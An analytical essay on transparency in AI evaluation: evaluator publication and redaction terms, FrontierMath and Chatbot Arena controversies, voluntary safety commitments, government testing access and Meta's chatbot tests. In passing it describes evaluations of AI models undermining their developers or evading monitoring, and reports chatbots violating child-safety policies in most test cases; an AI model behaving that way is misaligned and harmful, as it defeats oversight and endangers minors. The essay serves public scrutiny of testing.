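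The weakest part of these terms is that Anthropic interprets the categories itself. "Confidential intellectual property" could cover a single line of code or nearly everything the company knows about training, and no outside party settles disagreements. METR can say publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was reasonable. Readers would then know about the dispute but would have to rely on one side's account of it.

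Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. In July 2026, for example, SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted copy of the assessment and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic also kept the right to veto or redact the review.

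METR published its own review of 20 October under similar terms, because Anthropic had commissioned it before announcing the new terms. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Discussions before publication led to small wording changes and improvements to an experiment, but changed no conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but published reports cannot show how often developers use a veto.

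### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

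*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet. Under the standard Anthropic set out in October, an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. One client's fees need not make a firm of Accenture's size dependent, and a small evaluator would have more to fear from losing its only large customer. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. And if Anthropic treats Accenture as a new evaluator, which seems likely, Anthropic both pays for the reports and approves them.

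METR says it is funded by donations, refuses gifts made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, and will disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Anthropic has been discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether the nonprofits could pay for some trial embedded assessments themselves. That would keep the developer's money out of the assessment, but only evaluators with generous donors could afford it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aimed to propose by 15 December how governments might support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

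### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for a first phase of embedded assessments. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI promised each evaluator access based on its assessment's needs, which can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible.

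Apollo has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and one mainly on whether OpenAI would detect models trying to do so. According to Apollo's account of the publication terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

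These terms are better for readers than the 2025 clause, which allowed OpenAI to refuse a report for any reason. The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable may still be hard to enforce. A developer that dislikes a finding can often point to something confidential in the evidence for it, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether confidentiality was the real reason for the redaction.

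Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report it. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

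There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong, especially about other teams' work, and may talk more freely if they know their casual remarks will not be published. But some of the most useful things an embedded evaluator learns, such as whether managers overruled a safety concern, may leave no written trace, so OpenAI would effectively decide whether the public hears of them.

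METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. Because the run is the company's largest, the choice does not look like an attempt to steer METR towards something harmless. METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

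Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for a report written for outsiders. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

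Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and he considers all four partners good choices. But he argues that access tailored to each assessment falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The criticism of the limited access seems fair, because an evaluator that can see only what its agreed assessment requires is less likely to find a problem nobody thought to include.

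### The terms compared

The table sets the main arrangements side by side. The column for new evaluators describes Anthropic's lowest tier.

| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Anthropic, new evaluators | Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves publication | OpenAI, in writing | Anthropic | Nobody; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes; OpenAI may request redactions |
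| What the developer may remove | Anything, since it can refuse approval | Anything, since it can refuse approval | Information in predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Whether the evaluator may flag redactions | No such right in the excerpts | No such right announced | Yes, and it may say whether they were reasonable | Yes, and it may explain their effect on its conclusions |
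| Whether it may cite staff interviews | Only with OpenAI's approval | Only with Anthropic's approval | No separate rule announced | Only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Who pays | OpenAI offers payment, which some decline | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | METR accepts no money from AI companies | OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer payment |

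Between 2025 and late 2026, the developers largely gave up the power to block reports by the evaluators with the most favorable contract terms, but they kept the power to remove evidence from those reports. How much the public gains therefore depends on how the developers use redactions and whether readers can tell.

### How to judge a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against people's interests. METR (2025) saw both the full and the redacted versions, so it could check what had been removed. It assessed whether Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions and whether the public version indicated them accurately.

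The second criterion matters because readers cannot account for missing information they don't know about. METR's own early 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* did not meet this criterion because it left some removals unmarked.

Readers also need to know whether the missing material affects the conclusion. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. A list like this lets readers see what kind of material is missing without revealing confidential details.

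The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were far more serious. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had the same rights for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day and describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

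In both cases Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This permission was broader than the predefined categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, possibly because the two sides had agreed on these assessments before the announcement. Anthropic said its redactions to the first report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The report was about how much AI speeds up AI research, so almost any good evidence might help a competitor. The redactions could therefore meet both of METR's 2025 criteria and still leave readers with little evidence beyond METR's own statements.

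That may be acceptable when the alternative is that no outsider sees the evidence at all. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator might have read it differently. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. Readers still would not see the evidence, but they could find out whether the evaluators agreed about it.

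## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: undisclosed funding and private test runs

Developers also use outside tests to advertise how capable their models are, and two of the best-known drew heavy criticism in early 2025. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and readers of its results did not know that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the answers. Readers of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, did not know how many versions of a model a company had tried before one score appeared. Neither test produces results that would help an attacker, so the security arguments for confidentiality hardly apply.

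### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems had to be new and secret so that no model could have trained on them. Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

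On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention who owned the problems or could see them. It explained this a month later, after people complained online. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold.

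The contract let Epoch test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the scores, which was more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts gave evaluators. But Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly name the company as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI's sponsorship was therefore undisclosed for about six weeks, and OpenAI then announced a record score on the benchmark.

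Epoch was more to blame for what the mathematicians didn't know. The contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying for the work, but it told only some of them. Epoch apologised for this and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose OpenAI's role. If they had known, some contributors might have refused to help OpenAI, or charged it more than they would charge a nonprofit.

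It is hard to know whether OpenAI's access raised o3's score. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3, and OpenAI had probably had them for only a few months. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If it scores dozens of experimental versions on the same problems and keeps whichever does best, its results on those problems will tend to improve faster than its models' general ability at mathematics. OpenAI's competitors could not do this, because they had no access to the problems.

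The usual way to settle such doubts is a held-out set, meaning questions that the developer has never seen. One Epoch official had suggested that its set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that the team was still working on it. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained about the conflicting statements and pointed out that OpenAI would own and see the questions in the held-out set, though not the solutions. The questions are much less useful without the answers, but a company that wanted to cheat could pay mathematicians to solve them. Fortune (2025) advised readers to look very closely at whatever OpenAI released next.

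### Epoch's later practice

When Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath results, it now discloses what OpenAI can see. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and to the solutions of 237. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions, which answers Romer's objection for that tier.

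Epoch also reports separate scores for the two groups of problems, so readers can look for signs that OpenAI's access helped. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are fairly good evidence against a large advantage, but the easier tiers have only 53 held-out problems. Chance alone could move the score on those problems by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

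Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists OpenAI as a client for the original benchmark and two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, without giving the amounts. On the same page, Epoch promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Epoch gets most of its money from donors, including a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so it could probably afford to lose OpenAI as a client.

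Even after FrontierMath's sponsor was disclosed, outside mathematicians had little chance to find errors in the test because only a dozen of its problems are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full review, Epoch released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

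*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and philanthropists pay for held-out tests outside the AI companies, with strict control over access. That would remove the sponsor's advantage, but someone other than the test's makers would still have to check the questions.

### How votes become a ranking

Researchers at several American and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A user types in a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates a strength for each competitor. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that voters prefer the one with strength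 a is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. The method can then compare two models even if voters never saw them paired. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time, the method predicts that they will prefer A to C about 69% of the time.

The Arena then converts the strengths to scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead only about 52%. Each score has a margin of error, which shrinks as more votes come in.

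The method assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of its performance, but they are not if a company enters several versions and publishes only the one that did best.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on the Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had probably entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users.

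The entry's name did include the word "Experimental", but most people who look at a ranking see only that a company's new model is second. On 8 April LMArena, which ran the Arena, said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that LMArena would tighten its rules. The statement is reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version of Maverick to the Arena.

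### How many versions companies tried

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. The Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under codenames and shares the scores only with the company. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues used a program to collect 5,864 comparisons and ask the anonymous models who they were, and many answered. Google had 10 private variants, Amazon had 7, and Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that can interpret images. No academic laboratory appeared to have any.

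These counts are approximate, because models can misidentify their developer and 14 models could not be matched to a company. The three months fell just before a major Meta launch, which may exaggerate the difference between Meta and its competitors. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said that their experience of entering models there had prompted the research.

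A company that can hide its failures gains from extra attempts, as the earlier example of five noisy tests showed. Singh and colleagues simulated this for a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Publishing only the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points, but the paper's summary of the same simulation reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. The size of the gain depends on how much the variants' scores are assumed to vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so neither is a good measure of what Meta gained.

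Singh and colleagues found firmer evidence in a small experiment on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each pair's margins of error overlapped, so the order within each pair could easily have been reversed. But a company that saw both scores and published one would naturally choose the higher.

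### The advantage of seeing users' questions

A company with many models on the Arena also collects more of the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the experiment, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

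These questions are useful because users repeat them. About 7% of those asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the amount of Arena data, and compared their answers with those of one of Meta's small Llama models.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the Llama model on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) |
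|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena-style questions but did not improve on the general test. LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, rather than the Arena itself. The objection is fair, although the fixed set's results usually match the Arena's rankings closely. The experiment also can't show whether any company trained on the data this way.

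### The operators' reply

According to The Decoder, LMArena first pointed out that it ranks only models that companies release. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that chooses which variant to release also chooses which score to publish. Willison was not surprised that companies able to do this ranked at the top.

LMArena's fuller reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, was more persuasive. LMArena said the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points through luck, and this bonus would disappear as new votes arrived. LMArena argued that any larger gain would have to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model was part of the Arena's purpose.

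LMArena was right to separate luck from real improvement. If Meta tries 27 variants and releases the one that people actually prefer, its users benefit. But luck may add more than 11 points when there are fewer votes. Random error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes, the minimum under the Arena's current rules, the same choice would add about 19 points by luck. Real improvement also helps users only if the company releases the version it tested, which Meta did not do with Maverick. A variant can also win votes for its style rather than its substance. Willison mentions that voters tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

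The two sides also disagreed about whether the Arena had favoured large companies. LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and it had tested nine for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. A smaller laboratory could have read the old policy and entered only one model. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

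### What changed at the Arena

LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. The table compares the main requests from Singh and colleagues with Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same rules on these points.

| Request from Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
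|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models only to the company |
| Publish a limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| List all the models removed from the Arena | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |

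Arena also made two changes of its own. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than 10 variants at once. This broader rule should remove most of the effect of luck. The second change addresses the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again.

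A company can still withdraw an unreleased model partway through its test, although Arena will not stop a public model's test once it has begun. Readers cannot tell from the preliminary label whether a company tried one version or 27. Arena could publish how many variants each company tested while keeping the prototypes' scores private.

Epoch's disclosures about OpenAI would not fill this gap, because knowing who paid for a test and who saw the answers does not tell a reader how many attempts lie behind a score. A full count of attempts at FrontierMath would not have revealed OpenAI's ownership of the problems either. Epoch does report repeated attempts in its own tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the hardest problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch published both the model's score on each run (13%) and its combined score (17%).

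## Voluntary promises to publish test results, 2023–2026

Developers gain more from publishing a record score in mathematics than from publishing safety test results, so governments have asked them to promise to report on safety. The largest developers have made such promises since 2023, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. Many have also published their own safety policies.

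### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised that their own staff and outsiders would attack new models to find faults, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to publish a report for "all new significant model public releases". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company had conducted and the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit for release. This wording is broad enough to include commissioned tests.

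The companies kept wide discretion over what they publish and when. They have to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself. A company could use this exception to withhold even the bare finding that its model helps novices grow a virus. It does not have to report on a model it abandons, because that model was never publicly released. There is no penalty for failing to publish a report and no deadline, so a report can appear after the launch. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research centre GovAI, points out that the companies also did not promise to brief senior managers on the results before a launch, or to let outside experts test the final version.

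It is also unclear which models need a report. The July signatories limited the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every major model since. If it means the time of each model's release, a company has to report only on a model more powerful than all its rivals' models. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) that September, in a version that compares each new model with the company's own best one.

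Sixteen companies agreed to a second set of promises in Seoul in May 2024. They included xAI and several developers from outside the United States, such as Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would explain how the company assesses severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came too close to them.

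The Seoul signatories promised less about individual test results. They agreed to consider outside evaluators' findings "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments. They could withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is better than a blanket exception for trade secrets because each company has to weigh the public's interest against its own, although the company makes that judgment itself. Signatories should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

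*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests a more exact reading of the Seoul promises, under which developers would disclose which outside bodies they had contracted to evaluate a model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Public disclosure would provide much of the information that a test registry would.

### Company frameworks

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable, even though nuclear power is a harsh standard for such a young industry.

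The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than the score for anyone trying to hold a company to its commitments. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a change log, outsiders have to compare the versions line by line to notice.

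### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

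The board committee is an improvement because it makes an evaluator's warning less likely to stay within the team being criticised. But the auditor assesses the company's controls, which need not involve testing what a model does. The reports go to the board, and none of the four layers includes the public. In this respect, the companies promised less in 2026 than some of them had in 2023.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

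| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Company frameworks | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Seven companies in July, eight in September, Apple in 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, others by February 2025 | Twelve companies by late 2025 | Six companies |
| Commissioned tests | Part of the public report | Companies consider the results "as appropriate" | Depends on the framework | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
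| Publication before release | No deadline | A deadline for frameworks, but not for test results | Depends on the framework | No promise to publish |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None in the frameworks themselves | None |

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

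OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, one of its safety advisers, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August.

It is hard to show that any of the three companies broke its promises. Google had promised a report for each significant public release, with no exception for experimental ones, but had not said when it would publish them. OpenAI's explanation holds if the frontier in the 2023 commitments moves over time, but not if it is fixed at GPT-4. xAI never signed those commitments, and in Seoul it promised to report on its models' capabilities and limitations without giving a date.

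The delays still mattered. People used Google's model for three weeks and xAI's for six without knowing the test results. If the results had been alarming, publication would have come too late for anyone outside the company to object to the launch. Google's distinction between experimental and general release would be reasonable if an experimental model went only to a few testers, but it is much weaker when anyone can use the model.

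### Attempts to score compliance

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

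The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. OpenAI lost points for how it reported limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed their models for all the risks listed in the commitments.

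Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company did privately, though only the commitment on public reports required publication, so a company with a low score could still have kept its promises. A company could also score well without publishing everything. Questions about particular models covered only each company's flagship, so releasing a lesser model without a report did not lower the score. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a late report earned as much credit as a prompt one, and the score did not reflect how many unfavourable tests a report left out. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that sign such commitments publish what they have done about each one, for example after six months.

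SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, used a simpler method for Chinese developers, counting the releases that came with safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent, released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

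The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also begins two years before the first White House commitments, and it probably includes minor variants that few developers would report on separately. Without a similar count for American developers, readers cannot tell how far behind the Chinese companies are. Only one of the nine, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), was among the first Seoul signatories, so most of the others had not made that promise in 2024. Still, when about 95% of releases come with no safety information, a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence for any one release. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* adds that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released version 3.2 of its model for anyone to download.

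### Government tests by invitation

Government institutes could fill some of these gaps, but most also depend on companies' cooperation. Four major developers reportedly agreed to testing by UK AISI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but three had not yet provided access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

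UK AISI has named the models in some of its published results but not in others. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models but identified them only by colours. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models they had tested before release, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each report came out after the model had launched.

The American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Readers can learn from this total that testing is common, but not which models CAISI tested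 or how they performed.

CAISI said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed, so the tests did some good without publication. But once a fix works, CAISI could report the finding without the details.

In China, CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the government, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low and nine as medium, but reported most results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

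Anonymous results can show a government or a researcher how common a fault is, but they do little to help a bank choose a model. If CAICT told each developer its own rating, the developer of the safest model could announce that rating. The developer of the next-safest model would then have reason to do the same, by the unravelling argument. A tester could therefore get some of the benefit of naming models without naming any itself, if it let companies disclose their ratings and confirmed them on request.

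### When a government withdraws the invitation

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This concern is legitimate if a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, but it justifies a short delay at most.

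Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. It said only a group of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched more models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, calls the reports that UK AISI would not get to test these models the second blow to the institute that month.

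On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But evaluators have so little time before a launch that losing access for a few weeks can prevent them from testing a model before it is released.

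None of this had to do with anything UK AISI had published. A tester that depends on invitations can lose access because of a diplomatic decision or because a company disliked its last report. It therefore has a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks it to be, as METR's restraint over redactions showed. There is no public evidence that UK AISI or CAISI has softened a finding to keep a developer's goodwill, but outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

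Testers have more freedom with models that anyone can download. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models without needing the company's cooperation. But CAISI had another reason to be frank about DeepSeek, because CAISI is part of a department that promotes American industry. As a result, the public could learn more about the faults of a foreign competitor's models than about those of the American models CAISI tests by agreement.

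A government institute can at least say when it has not been invited to test a model. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. METR tells its staff to avoid such remarks because they could reveal its other tests. A government institute could largely avoid this problem for released models by listing every major launch and whether it had tested the model beforehand. Readers would then also know which results to ask for.

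## Meta's chatbot tests in court and the law on product claims

A lawsuit can make public a test result that a company never promised to publish. In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. At the trial in February 2026, the court heard about tests in which Meta had tried to make an AI chatbot break its rules for conversations with minors. Meta ran these tests itself, but the state could have obtained a commissioned report from an outside evaluator in much the same way.

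### The results and Meta's reply

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified about the tests as an expert witness. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, NYU Tandon, reports that the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. News reports of the trial gave failure rates of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a group that combined sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. The results dated from June 2025, about eight months before the public learned of them.

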